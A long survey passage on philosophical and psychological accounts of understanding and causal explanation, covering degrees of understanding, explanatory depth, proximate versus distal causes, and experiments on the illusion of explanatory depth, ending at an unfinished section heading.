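
In 2015, Paulina Sliwa went further than Grimm and argued that understanding reduces to knowledge of facts, which is both necessary and sufficient for it. On this view, if the chief tells the boy that a loose connection heats up and that the heat can set fire to the insulation, the boy understands more because he knows more. The view also offers a way to settle the dispute over degrees, since knowledge of each fact could be all or nothing while understanding grows with the number of relevant facts a person knows.

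Hills denies that her six abilities consist of extra items of knowledge. A Lewis Carroll dialogue that Grimm mentions suggests why. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, and he won't however many further statements of this kind he accepts. Similarly, the boy could learn every sentence of the chief's report and still be unable to use them to answer a new question. Sliwa's defenders can reply that someone who couldn't use the sentences wouldn't count as knowing them. But that reply makes abilities part of knowledge, which brings their view close to Hills's.

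Christoph Kelp's thought experiment supports the opposite conclusion. He imagines a being that knows everything, including which propositions follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. The being seems to understand everything, so understanding can't require doing either. Philosophers who identify understanding with abilities will deny that the being understands, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they had no reason to think it did in the first place.

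Kvanvig argues against the other half of the reduction, the claim that understanding requires knowledge. Suppose a reader enters a room full of falsified history books and happens to pick up the only accurate one. She learns from it that the Comanches dominated the southern plains in the eighteenth century because of their superior horsemanship. Most philosophers think this kind of luck prevents her from knowing it. Kvanvig thinks she still understands it, because she grasps how the facts fit together. According to Hannon, several others, including Grimm and Kareem Khalifa, hold that luck which rules out knowledge also rules out understanding. The example doesn't apply to the boy in any case, because his belief about the wiring isn't lucky and his difficulty is in using it.

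### What the degrees measure

Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* defines a scale from minimal to ideal understanding. Minimal understanding is what any understanding requires. Understanding is ideal if it is logically impossible for anyone to understand the matter better. How close someone must come to the ideal before we say without qualification that she understands depends on the context. For example, Khalifa knows that pressing the pedal makes his car move, which is enough understanding to drive the car but not to repair it.

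How well someone understands a fact depends mainly on her grasp of what Khalifa calls its explanatory nexus, which is all its correct explanations and the relations between them. Other things being equal, she understands the fact better if she grasps more of these explanations, more important ones, or the same ones in more detail. She also understands it better if she grasps how they are related. For example, two students may both know that exposure and infection contribute to fever, but one thinks they act separately while the other knows that exposure acts only through infection. The second student understands the fever better, even though both can name the same causes.

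This comes close to making causal completeness the measure of understanding, though Khalifa also accepts explanations that are not causal. He wonders in a footnote whether indirect explanations, such as exposure in this case, belong to the nexus. If they don't, he would count grasping them under a second standard, which concerns scientific knowledge of the nexus, and he thinks it matters little which standard applies. Exposure would add to understanding either way.

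Kelp defines the greatest possible understanding of a phenomenon as fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it, and he measures a person's degree of understanding by how close she comes to that. Knowing the causes is only part of this measure, because knowing the effects counts too. A medical student who learns that fever speeds up the heart understands fever better on Kelp's account, though she is no better at explaining why anyone has a fever.

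*Explicating Objectual Understanding* (Baumberger 2019) measures understanding of a whole subject along three separate dimensions. A person who is sufficiently committed to a theory of the subject understands it to the degree that she can use the theory, that the theory fits the facts, and that her commitment to it is justified. The theory need not explain anything, so a botanist could understand a group of plants to some degree through a system that merely classifies them. Baumberger thus rejects causal completeness as the general measure, though for a subject like disease, a theory without causes would leave out many of the facts.

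None of these proposals ranks every pair of people. Khalifa gives the example of two people, one with a very accurate explanation but a weak grasp of the evidence for it, and another with a less accurate explanation but a firm grasp of its evidence. It may be impossible to say which of them understands better. The comparison is straightforward when one person grasps everything the other does and more, and Khalifa says that science often progresses this way.

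### A logic of better understanding

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds a formal logic for such comparisons. The chief and the boy can serve as its two agents. Let p be the fact that the house burned down, which both of them know. Every explanation in the logic has a grade, which is a whole number from 0 upwards. An agent understands why p at level n if she knows p and has an explanation of p, with a grade of at least n, that holds up in every situation she can't rule out. Her degree of understanding is the highest level she reaches, or 0 if she reaches none. Then

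the chief understands why p better than the boy if and only if the boy knows p and degree(chief, p) > degree(boy, p)

The boy has to know p because Wei compares people only on a fact that both of them know.

Level 1 is knowing why. The boy's explanation, "the wiring was faulty", has grade 1, so he reaches level 1 and no further. Level 2 represents ordinary understanding, which on Wei's view also takes an explanation of why the first explanation works. An earlier logic of Wei's, from 2024, stated this requirement outright. With t₁ : p for "t₁ explains p", an agent understands why p if there are explanations t₁ and t₂ such that she knows

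t₂ : (t₁ : p)

For the chief, t₁ is the faulty wiring and t₂ is the account of how a loose connection heats up and ignites the insulation. The 2026 logic replaces this formula with grades, so a grade 2 explanation stands for everything the chief has. The chief's degree is 2 and the boy's is 1, so the chief understands better. Higher levels stand for stricter standards, such as those of a fire scientist, and anyone who meets a higher standard also meets all the lower ones.

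Ideal understanding means reaching every finite level. Nobody can establish it by checking a finite list of standards, so Wei's proof rule for it needs infinitely many premises, one for each level. But the chief ranks above the boy whether or not anyone reaches the ideal, or even could reach it. In this respect the logic fits the weaker, comparative version of the old claim.

Suppose now that the chief has just arrived and can't tell whether the wiring or a candle started the fire. He has an explanation of grade 2 for each possibility. Neither of them will do by itself, since the wiring explanation fails in the situations where the candle did it, and the candle explanation fails in the others. The combined explanation "either the wiring or the candle" covers both. Wei allows such combinations but gives them a lower grade. If s and t both have a grade of at least 1, then

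grade(s or t) < the smaller of grade(s) and grade(t)

and if either of them has grade 0, so does the combination. The chief's either/or explanation therefore has a grade of at most 1. If the boy combined two explanations of grade 1, the result would have grade 0, which is too low for any understanding. Wei's reason is that the combination preserves the information that some explanation is available but loses the information about which one it is.

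Under this rule, oddly, the chief can count as knowing why the house burned down before he has found out whether the wiring or the candle caused the fire, because his combined explanation may have grade 1, and level 1 is knowing why. Earlier logics of knowing why avoided this problem by leaving out such combinations.

Wei doesn't say what makes one standard higher than another. Possible criteria include how specific an explanation is, how well it connects with the rest of what is known, and how well it holds up when circumstances change. Anyone applying the logic must first choose among these and weigh them against each other. Because degrees are numbers, any two people who know the fact will then be either equal or ranked one above the other, including pairs that Khalifa would leave unranked.

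The choice of standards also determines whether distal causes count toward a degree of understanding. The second explanation at level 2 covers how faulty wiring leads to a fire, but not why the wiring was faulty. A chief who discovered that mice had chewed the cable would know a more distal cause, but his degree of understanding would rise only if the chosen standards counted such causes. Likewise, a doctor could reach level 2 for the fever by learning how infection raises the body's temperature, without knowing where the patient caught the germ.

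## Whether an explanation improves as more causes are added

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes an explanation good. Some think every further piece of causal information improves an explanation, so the doctor would explain the fever better if she learned where the patient caught the germ. Others think a good explanation leaves most causes out.

### The whole causal history

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagined an "ideal text" for every fact. If a Geiger counter clicks near a rock, the ideal text for the clicking would state that the rock contains uranium, describe how uranium decays, derive the rate of decay from quantum mechanics, and trace the steps by which a particle entering the counter produces a click. The answer "because there's uranium in the rock" is only a fragment of this text, but Railton still called it explanatory because it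 makes a listener less uncertain about what the text contains. Explanations therefore lie on a continuum. Saying that a particle decayed "because it was unstable" ranks just above zero, since it at least rules out that something hit the particle, while a physics textbook ranks near the top.

A complete text doesn't have to show that the effect was likely. Railton describes a herbicide that cuts a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05. One sprayed plant survives anyway. The ideal text for its survival has to include the spraying, even though the spraying made survival less likely, and add that the plant survived by chance. If the process really is random, there is no reason why this plant survived and the one beside it died, so even the full text can't include one.

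Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, each of which has its own causes. Lewis also counts negative information as explanatory. If someone asks why a CIA man was in the room when a dignitary dropped dead, the answer "coincidence" is an explanation because it rules out a causal connection between his presence and the death.

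Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, described explaining an event as showing how it fits into a causal nexus, a network of processes and the interactions between them. A process is causal, on his view, if it can carry a mark. A moving car can carry a scratch, but its shadow is not a causal process, because a shadow bent by a wall straightens again once it has passed. Salmon also distinguished the causes that lead up to an event from the internal mechanisms that make it up. Exposure and infection lead up to a fever, while shivering and reduced blood flow to the skin are part of what the body does during it. One can therefore add causes to an explanation by going further back in time or by describing the event's internal mechanisms in more detail.

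None of the three expected anyone to possess a complete account. Lewis thought it very unlikely that anybody could know the whole history of an event, let alone convey it. Railton wanted science to be able to produce any part of the ideal text on request, without ever writing out the whole. That is a more attractive ideal than a finished text, and it resembles the view that understanding consists of abilities, but it leaves open which part to produce. For example, the moon's pull on the car is as much a part of the crash's history as the ice is, but nobody investigating the crash would want to know about it.

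### Removing what makes no difference

If every phenomenon can in principle be described in the language of fundamental physics, then biologists and economists always leave something out. Kinney points out in *Getting the Details Just Right* (2018) that this raises the question of why a less detailed explanation is sometimes better. The philosopher Brian Weatherson calls this the "Goldilocks problem", since an explanation must have neither too much detail nor too little.

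Michael Strevens proposed a procedure for getting it right in his book *Depth* (2008), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates with a breaking window. Some invented numbers make the steps easier to follow. Begin with a detailed description of the causes:

- A red stone weighing half a kilogram hits the window at 10 metres per second.
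- The moon pulls on the stone as it flies.
- This pane breaks if a hard object hits it with more than 10 joules of energy.

The stone's energy is ½mv² = ½ × 0.5 × 10² = 25 joules, so these premises entail that the window breaks. The reasoning also has to go from cause to effect, so inferring the stone from the broken glass would not be an explanation.

Strevens then removes one item at a time and checks whether the rest still entails that the window breaks. The moon's pull slightly affects where each splinter lands, but the other premises entail the breaking without it, so he drops it. He drops the stone's colour for the same reason. He keeps the impact because nothing else in the description would break the glass.

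The next step is to make the remaining claims as general as possible. "With more than 10 joules of energy" can replace the exact weight and speed. The finished explanation is that a hard object hit the pane with more than 10 joules of energy, which is enough to break it.

One could weaken it further, to "either a hard object hit the pane or a sonic boom did", which would still entail the breaking but would explain it poorly. Strevens rules this out by requiring that the processes an explanation groups together be physically similar, a condition he calls cohesion. Most of the criticism concerns this condition. Ecologists use one pair of equations for lions hunting zebras and for spiders catching flies, though the two processes have little in common physically. Strevens has to call explanations based on those equations shallow when they stand alone. Angela Potochnik replies that the ecologists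 who use them seem quite content. It is also unclear whether physics provides any objective measure of how similar two processes are.

These objections don't affect the removal step, which doesn't depend on how distant a cause is. The description above began with the impact, so it didn't mention the girl who threw the stone. If it had begun a second earlier, the procedure would have kept her throw, because nothing else would have set the stone moving. The procedure removes the moon wherever the description begins. Strevens therefore gives a reason to omit causes that make no difference, but no reason to prefer the nearest ones.

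### A pigeon and a magnet

In 1992, Stephen Yablo gave an example in which extra detail seems to make an explanation worse. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "Scarlet" describes the triangle more specifically than "red", but she would also have pecked if it had been crimson. Yablo's principle of proportionality holds that a cause should contain enough to bring about the effect and no more than the effect requires, so the cause of her pecking is that the triangle was red, not that it was scarlet.

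Laura Franklin-Hall objects to basing such judgments on what-if questions because the answers depend on the alternatives one considers. Suppose the trainer owns only scarlet and blue cards. Then any card that isn't scarlet is blue, so whether a card is scarlet makes exactly as much difference to Sophie as whether it is red. We can use proportionality to choose the right amount of detail only after deciding what else the card might have been.

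Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that some explanations work by discarding nearly all the causal detail. Their subject was what physicists call universality. As a magnet warms towards the temperature at which it stops being magnetic, its magnetism fades in a characteristic way. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks. In both cases the quantity is roughly proportional to

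(T_c − T)^β

where T is the temperature and T_c the critical one. For many fluids and some magnets β is about 0.33, although water and magnets are made of very different things. Physicists explain the agreement with a method called renormalisation. They repeatedly average over small regions of the material and check which of its properties still affect the result. The kinds of atom drop out. What remains is mainly the number of dimensions and certain symmetries. A very simple model with the right dimensions and symmetries, known as a minimal model, can then stand in for all of these materials.

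A full list of the causes at work in one magnet would not explain why water behaves like that magnet. This is a good argument against the idea that detail always helps, but it concerns a question about many systems at once. Someone who asks why this particular magnet lost its magnetism at noon needs to know about the heater. Showing that the atoms don't matter also provides substantial information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a generalisation covering very different systems remains incomplete until somebody explains how they come to behave alike.

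Making a cause less specific, as when we replace "scarlet" with "red", is easy to confuse with removing a cause altogether, as when we ignore the moon. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, finds that philosophers who praise explanations for being abstract have four different kinds of abstractness in mind.

### More relevant details

This criticism was aimed mainly at philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms, above all Carl Craver. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in a nerve cell. Their model included channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but not the molecules that open and close them. Craver called the model a sketch of a mechanism and judged it a deficient explanation. Critics took him to believe that every added detail improves an explanation.

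Craver and David Kaplan answered in 2020 that they wanted more *relevant* details. For them, relevance depends on a contrast, because one explains why one thing happened instead of another. If a stone breaks a window, its exact speed is irrelevant to why the window broke instead of staying whole, but may be highly relevant to why it broke into forty pieces instead of four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also grants that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details.

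The encyclopedia questions whether "relevant" is easy to define. If it covers anything that affects any feature of the outcome, then an explanation of a gas's pressure has to include the exact forces between its molecules, which always have a slight effect. Mechanists want an explanation to describe the molecules' motion, but they don't demand this much detail. Specifying the contrast to be explained helps settle what is relevant. The forces between the molecules hardly matter when explaining why the pressure doubled instead of staying the same after a piston halved the volume, but they do matter when explaining why it rose by slightly less than double.

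The disagreement with Strevens shrinks once both sides fix the contrast, since both would then leave out the moon. They still disagree about whether an irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse or only longer. Elliott Sober takes the milder view that the worst one can say of such an explanation is that it "explains too much". But a listener who hears "because the triangle was scarlet" may well be misled into concluding that crimson would not have worked.

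Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that when we prefer less detailed explanations, we do so because they are more informative. "If a red half-kilogram stone hits a window at 10 metres per second, the window breaks" covers a single kind of impact. "If any hard object hits the window with more than 10 joules, it breaks" covers that kind and many others. Removing a detail from the "if" clause makes the statement stronger, so an explanation can lose details and still gain information about what the effect depends on.

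### Depth and distance

James Woodward judges an explanation by whether it enables someone to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For example, if a man takes birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant, the pills don't explain it, because he still wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them. Woodward argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a formula can pass this test even if it has exceptions, as long as it would continue to hold under a range of changes, a property he calls invariance.

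Invariance comes in degrees, and Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use it to define explanatory depth. One generalisation gives a deeper explanation than another if it holds under a wider range of interventions. Their simplest example relates a plant's height Y to the water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where a₁ and a₂ are constants and U stands for unknown sources of error. If this is roughly right, a gardener can work out how much taller the plant would have grown with another litre of water. But the formula breaks down if she pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. It explains something, though not very deeply. A theory of how plants grow would cover that case as well.

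Galileo's law for falling objects shows how large the difference can be. It relates the height h of a drop, in metres, to the time t it takes, in seconds:

h = 4.9t²

A stone dropped from 19.6 metres therefore takes 2 seconds to land. Newton's laws give the same answer, but for a short drop they give it through the formula

h = ½(GM/R²)t²

where M and R are the mass and radius of the planet and G is a constant. With this formula one can also work out what would happen on Mars, where the same drop would take about 3.3 seconds. Galileo's law, applied there, would still give 2. Newton's explanation is deeper because it shows how the time of the fall depends on the planet, which Galileo's law takes for granted.

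This isn't because Newton's laws apply to more things. Combining Galileo's law with Boyle's law for gases would cover both stones and balloons, but it wouldn't explain anything more about why the stone took 2 seconds. Similarly, if biologists found that a snail's neural circuit also occurs in people, they wouldn't learn anything more about what the circuit's behaviour depends on in the snail.

Newton's explanation also doesn't reach further back in time. Hitchcock and Woodward picture the event to be explained as a point at the top of a page, with causal chains running up to it. Lewis wanted more information along those chains, in the vertical direction. For the plant, that might be why it rained so much that summer, or how the water affected growth inside the stem. Hitchcock and Woodward don't object to this, but their own notion of depth is horizontal and concerns how much someone knows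 about a single step.

One doctor might know that exposure leads to infection and infection to fever. Another might not know how people catch the disease, but know how the temperature varies with the severity of the infection, the patient's age and the dose of a drug. The second doctor has the deeper explanation in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, although her causal chain is shorter. Neither account is more complete, because each lacks something the other has.

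Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that Woodward's test always favours physics, because a description of every particle would let someone answer more what-if questions than any description of germs and fevers. Woodward replies in part that broader variables can screen off finer ones. For example, once a physicist knows a gas's temperature and volume, the positions of the individual molecules usually make no further difference to its pressure.

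### Proximate and distal causes

Biologists have a long-standing version of the dispute about nearer and more distant causes. In 1961, Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had begun its migration on the night of 25 August. He gave two ultimate causes: warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, and the bird had inherited a constitution that made it respond to certain signals from its surroundings. He also gave two proximate causes: the days had shortened to a certain length, and a mass of cold air had arrived that day. He thought biologists needed both kinds to explain the migration fully.

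André Ariew has argued that evolutionary explanations concern populations, not events in the life of an individual. On this view, Mayr's ultimate causes are not simply earlier links in the chain that ends with this bird taking off. In an example of Sober's, a school admits children to a classroom only if they can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can, which depends on how she learned. Similarly, selection may explain why there are so many warblers that fly south when the days shorten, but whether it also explains why this warbler does is disputed.

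In 2011, Kevin Laland and colleagues made a different criticism, arguing that causes of Mayr's two kinds feed into each other. A peahen's preference for long tails is a proximate cause of her choice of mate. Over many generations, choices like hers determine which tails evolve, and the tails affect which preferences evolve. Defenders of Mayr reply that one can still ask how the preference works in a living bird and, separately, why birds have it. That seems right, and it preserves Mayr's division as one between two questions, even if biologists cannot assign every cause to only one kind. But then an ultimate cause doesn't improve the answer to the proximate question, because it answers a separate question.

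A cause usually explains a single event less well the more distant it is. If each link in a chain would hold in nine out of ten circumstances, independently of the others, a chain of five links would hold in only about 59 per cent of them (0.9⁵). Lewis gave the example of a letter of recommendation that gets one person a job, so that someone else has to work elsewhere, and eventually people meet, marry and have children who would otherwise never have existed. The letter is a cause of those children's existence, but almost any small change along the way would have broken the connection.

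The reverse happens when a distal cause can reach its effect by several routes. Suppose a contaminated well supplies a household, and a boy falls ill after drinking a glass of its water. The family also washes its salad in the water and mixes it into the milk. Say that each of the three would infect him with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. His risk is then

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

Taking away the glass lowers his chance of illness only to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, while closing the well lowers it to zero. The glass actually made him ill, but his illness depended far more on the well. An explanation that listed all three routes would be as useful for predicting his illness, but it would be longer, and his parents would have to act on each route separately.

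The same pattern appears in history. Kim Sterelny contrasts tracing the events that led to the First World War, including the assassination in Sarajevo, with explaining why the rival alliances made a war likely whatever set it off. If a different crisis would have started the war a year later, someone who knows only about the assassination doesn't know why war was so likely.

Philosophers usually discuss the medical example of smoking as a question of detail. Sober suggested that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that smoking makes a difference to most cases, while any single carcinogen does so in only a small share. The same holds for causes closer to the cancer, since the mutations that smoke leaves in the lung vary from one tumour to another.

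Smoking is also something people can stop. R. G. Collingwood observed that people often call whatever they could have controlled "the cause". When a car skids on a bend and overturns, the driver may blame the speed, the surveyor the road surface, and the manufacturer the design of the car. All three may be right. A person therefore has a reason to look for a cause they can control, which can be a distal one, but their control doesn't make that cause more explanatory for everyone. The well is a better explanation than the glass because the illness would still have been likely without the glass.

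### Trees of nested explanations

Petkov (2021), in *The Degrees of Understanding and the Inferential Component of Understanding*, tries to measure how well a group of explanations fits together. He thinks Khalifa's notion of an explanatory nexus, meaning all the correct explanations of a fact and the relations between them, is too vague to measure, so he arranges explanations from a single theory in a tree instead. The root is a general explanation of why any of a range of outcomes can occur. Each branch answers a question that narrows the range, until one outcome is left.

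Petkov's toy example is the death of Julius Caesar. Did he die naturally, or did someone kill him? If someone killed him, was it by poison, stabbing or drowning? If by stabbing, did the knives reach his heart or his lungs? In the best case, each answer halves the possibilities, so three questions pick out one of eight outcomes, and N outcomes require log₂N questions, rounded up. On this measure, a person understands an outcome better if she can distinguish it from more alternatives and needs fewer further answers to do so.

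He applies the method to the ecology of predators and prey. The root is the general assumption that a population depends on its own birth and death rates, its environment and other species. One branch covers prey that reproduce without limit, whose number N grows at the rate

dN/dt = rN

where r is their birth rate. Another adds P predators, which catch prey at a rate a, turn them into new predators with an efficiency e, and die at a rate q:

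dN/dt = rN − aNP
dP/dt = eaNP − qP

If there are no predators, P is zero and the first of these equations becomes the equation for unlimited growth. A student who sees this knows both explanations and how they are related.

The tree, however, measures something closer to a doctor's skill at quickly telling a fever due to infection from one due to heatstroke or a drug. It does not measure how far back someone can trace causes. Petkov excludes the assassins' motives and the political situation in Rome, because mixing them with the forensic questions would make the structure unmanageable. Someone could therefore reach the end of every branch without knowing why anyone wanted Caesar dead. There is also no reason to expect nature to divide into neat halves, so a lopsided tree may be the accurate one.

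### What "complete" can mean

Since nobody can give the whole causal history of an event, "complete" needs a more modest definition. One can be made by combining Craver and Kaplan's contrasts with Woodward's test:

An explanation of why P happened instead of Q is complete relative to a set of variables if it includes every variable in the set that could have made the difference and shows how the outcome depends on them.

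Suppose we ask why a patient has a fever instead of a normal temperature. If the set of causes contains infection but not exposure, an explanation that cites infection can be complete. If the set also contains exposure, the same explanation is correct but incomplete, because keeping the patient away from the germ would have prevented the fever. An explanation can also be complete when chance is involved, as with the surviving milkweed, even though nobody could say why that plant lived and its neighbour died.

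Choosing a short list of variables can make an explanation complete, but the choice also limits what the explanation can show, and anyone can check those limits. The infection system in the opening example leaves out exposure, so it cannot show whether a week away from the germ would help, though it may be good enough for deciding whether to give a drug.

On this definition, adding a distal cause makes an explanation more complete if the cause could have made a difference to the contrast being explained and the explanation shows how. That holds for the germ and the well, but not for the moon. A more complete explanation won't necessarily give better predictions. Hitchcock and Woodward note that a theory of plant growth with many more variables may predict a plant's height less accurately than the simple formula for water and fertiliser, because the formula was fitted directly to measurements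 of such plants.

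## Experiments on how much causal detail people have and expect

Psychologists have measured how much people think they know about the causes of everyday things, when an explanation seems complete to them, and how much they require someone else to know before saying that person understands.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own grasp of mechanisms. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items. Later they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

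People rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and much smaller for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for the plots of films. Ordinary boastfulness should have inflated ratings for all kinds of knowledge equally. One likely reason for the difference is that it is harder to tell when an explanation is complete than when a recipe is finished.

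Three studies with 607 people in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) again found that people overestimate how well they understand devices. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) tested 48 children in each of three school grades and found that second and fourth graders already did so.

The fall is usually modest, however, and not all of it comes from explaining. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. In two further experiments, with 327 and 264 people, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The third experiment also replaced four of the devices with snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. The average ratings before and after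 were:

| Experiment | The item they explained | The five other items | All six items, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | no such group |
| 2 | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3 | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

In the second experiment, people who copied the text also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as the explainers did, so some of the fall comes from answering the same question twice. In the third experiment, ratings fell by 0.21 points for the explained item and 0.15 for the copiers' items, a very small difference. The two groups also ended up unequal in size (119 explainers and 145 copiers), probably because some people gave up when they had to write an explanation.

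The middle column is surprising because people who had struggled to explain a zipper became less sure about helicopters, and even about snow. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson had people explain six devices out of twelve and found that ratings of the unexplained six fell even further than ratings of the explained ones. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained a week later. It seems that trying to explain one thing lowers people's confidence in their causal knowledge generally, whereas psychologists had usually described the effect as people finding a particular gap in what they know.

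### Why people overrate themselves

Perhaps people misread the first question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this idea on 83 students, who explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students rated their understanding in general, and others rated how well they understood the physical workings. In the second group, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper.

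So part of the illusion is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. But this confusion can't explain all of the illusion, because in their last two experiments, Meyers and colleagues told people to rate their ability to state how each step causes the next, and ratings still fell more among those who then tried to explain something.

Wilson mentions a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. People whose first rating was unusually high by chance will probably give a lower one next time. But those whose first rating was unusually low by chance should then give a higher one, so these chance errors can't by themselves lower the average of a group not selected for high ratings.

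People may also overestimate their understanding because they fail to separate what they know from what others know. Almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why. In a 2016 study that Wilson describes, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily available.

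In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) concludes that lay people's causal knowledge is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. He argues that people get by with sketchy theories and rely on others for the details. A standard that required each person to know the whole causal chain would therefore disqualify most people on most subjects, including many they handle well. But a sketchy theory may still not be enough for understanding. After trying to explain ordinary devices, the participants rated their own understanding between 3 and 4 out of 7.

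The ratings are still people's opinions of their own understanding. A person can lower a rating out of modesty without knowing any less, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) treats understanding and the sense of understanding as often disconnected. The experiments are good evidence that self-ratings are unreliable, but to find out what someone understands about a zipper, one has to examine their explanation or ask them about a jammed zipper. The results also concern knowledge of the outside world, not people's beliefs about the causes of their own behaviour, which are often wrong too.

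### When an explanation seems complete

Every causal explanation could go further, but some strike people as more complete than others. Korman and Khemlani (2018), in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked people to imagine they were teachers marking their students' explanations of invented topics. One topic was a factory device called a Zindo, which might engage a pump because someone releases a valve, and narrow an aperture because it engages the pump. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 50.

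| Explanation of why C happened | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | not included |

People judged the chain the most complete. Length can't explain this, because the two explanations below it also contain two statements, and people did not reliably judge them more complete than the single statement. The number of causes can't explain it either, because "A causes C, and B causes C" also gives two causes of C, but people thought it less complete than the chain. Korman and Khemlani propose that people imagine a chain as one connected course of events, whereas the other pairs of statements make them keep two possibilities in mind.

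A missing link has a similar effect. *New theory on explanatory completeness* summarises four later experiments by the same two psychologists, in which people preferred connected explanations to ones of the form "A causes X, and B causes C", where nothing connects the two halves. In *Explanatory Completeness*, participants chose questions to ask about chains of events, and they could detect missing links. The old joke that the Scythians have no flute-players because they have no vines has missing links of this kind, and a listener would know roughly where to ask for more.

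By this standard, people would presumably find "exposure caused infection, and infection caused the fever" more complete than "infection caused the fever". But the experiments do not show whether people would value exposure to the germ as a more distant cause. When "A causes C" becomes "A causes B, and B causes C", the addition can be seen as a step between A and C or as an earlier cause added before B. With an imaginary Zindo, we cannot tell which the participants had in mind.

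The participants also had no way of knowing whether any of the explanations was true. They judged only the form of each explanation, which can be excellent even when the explanation is false. Aristotle's account of thunder, for example, is mistaken but has no gaps in its causal chain, so it would probably have scored well.

### Simple explanations and detailed ones

Whether people like simple explanations depends on what is being simplified. In experiments, people choosing between one cause and several have often preferred the single cause. This can be sensible. If two independent diseases each affect one person in ten, only one person in a hundred has both, so a single disease that accounts for all the symptoms is often the better guess. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* reports evidence that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is likely before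 they consider the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. Participants favored simplicity more when causes always produced their effects than when chance was involved.

Jeffrey Zemla, Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues got a different result in 2017 when they used everyday explanations instead of artificial ones. Participants rated each explanation on quality and 20 other features. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, more complex explanations got higher quality ratings because they gave both more mechanisms and more detail. Korman and Khemlani cite a correlation of −0.65 between how incomplete an explanation seemed and how good people thought it was.

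In related experiments on everyday events, people generally preferred concrete explanations to abstract ones, and often did not rate an explanation lower for including details that made no difference to the outcome. Strevens's procedure for removing such details is therefore advice about how to explain, not a description of the explanations most people prefer.

Zemla and colleagues thought that people want more causes in everyday cases because they look for enough causes to make the outcome inevitable. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* offers a plainer reason, that people have learned from experience that events like those in the study tend to have many causes. Zemla (2023) later found, across five experiments, that the preference for few causes weakens when explanations describe mechanisms, because an explanation with more causal relations can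 include more information about how each of them works.

According to Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, people prefer complex explanations of complex matters but make better choices when they get only the information they need. For example, a patient deciding whether to take a drug may prefer a full explanation of the immune system but make a worse choice after reading it.

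### Whom people credit with understanding

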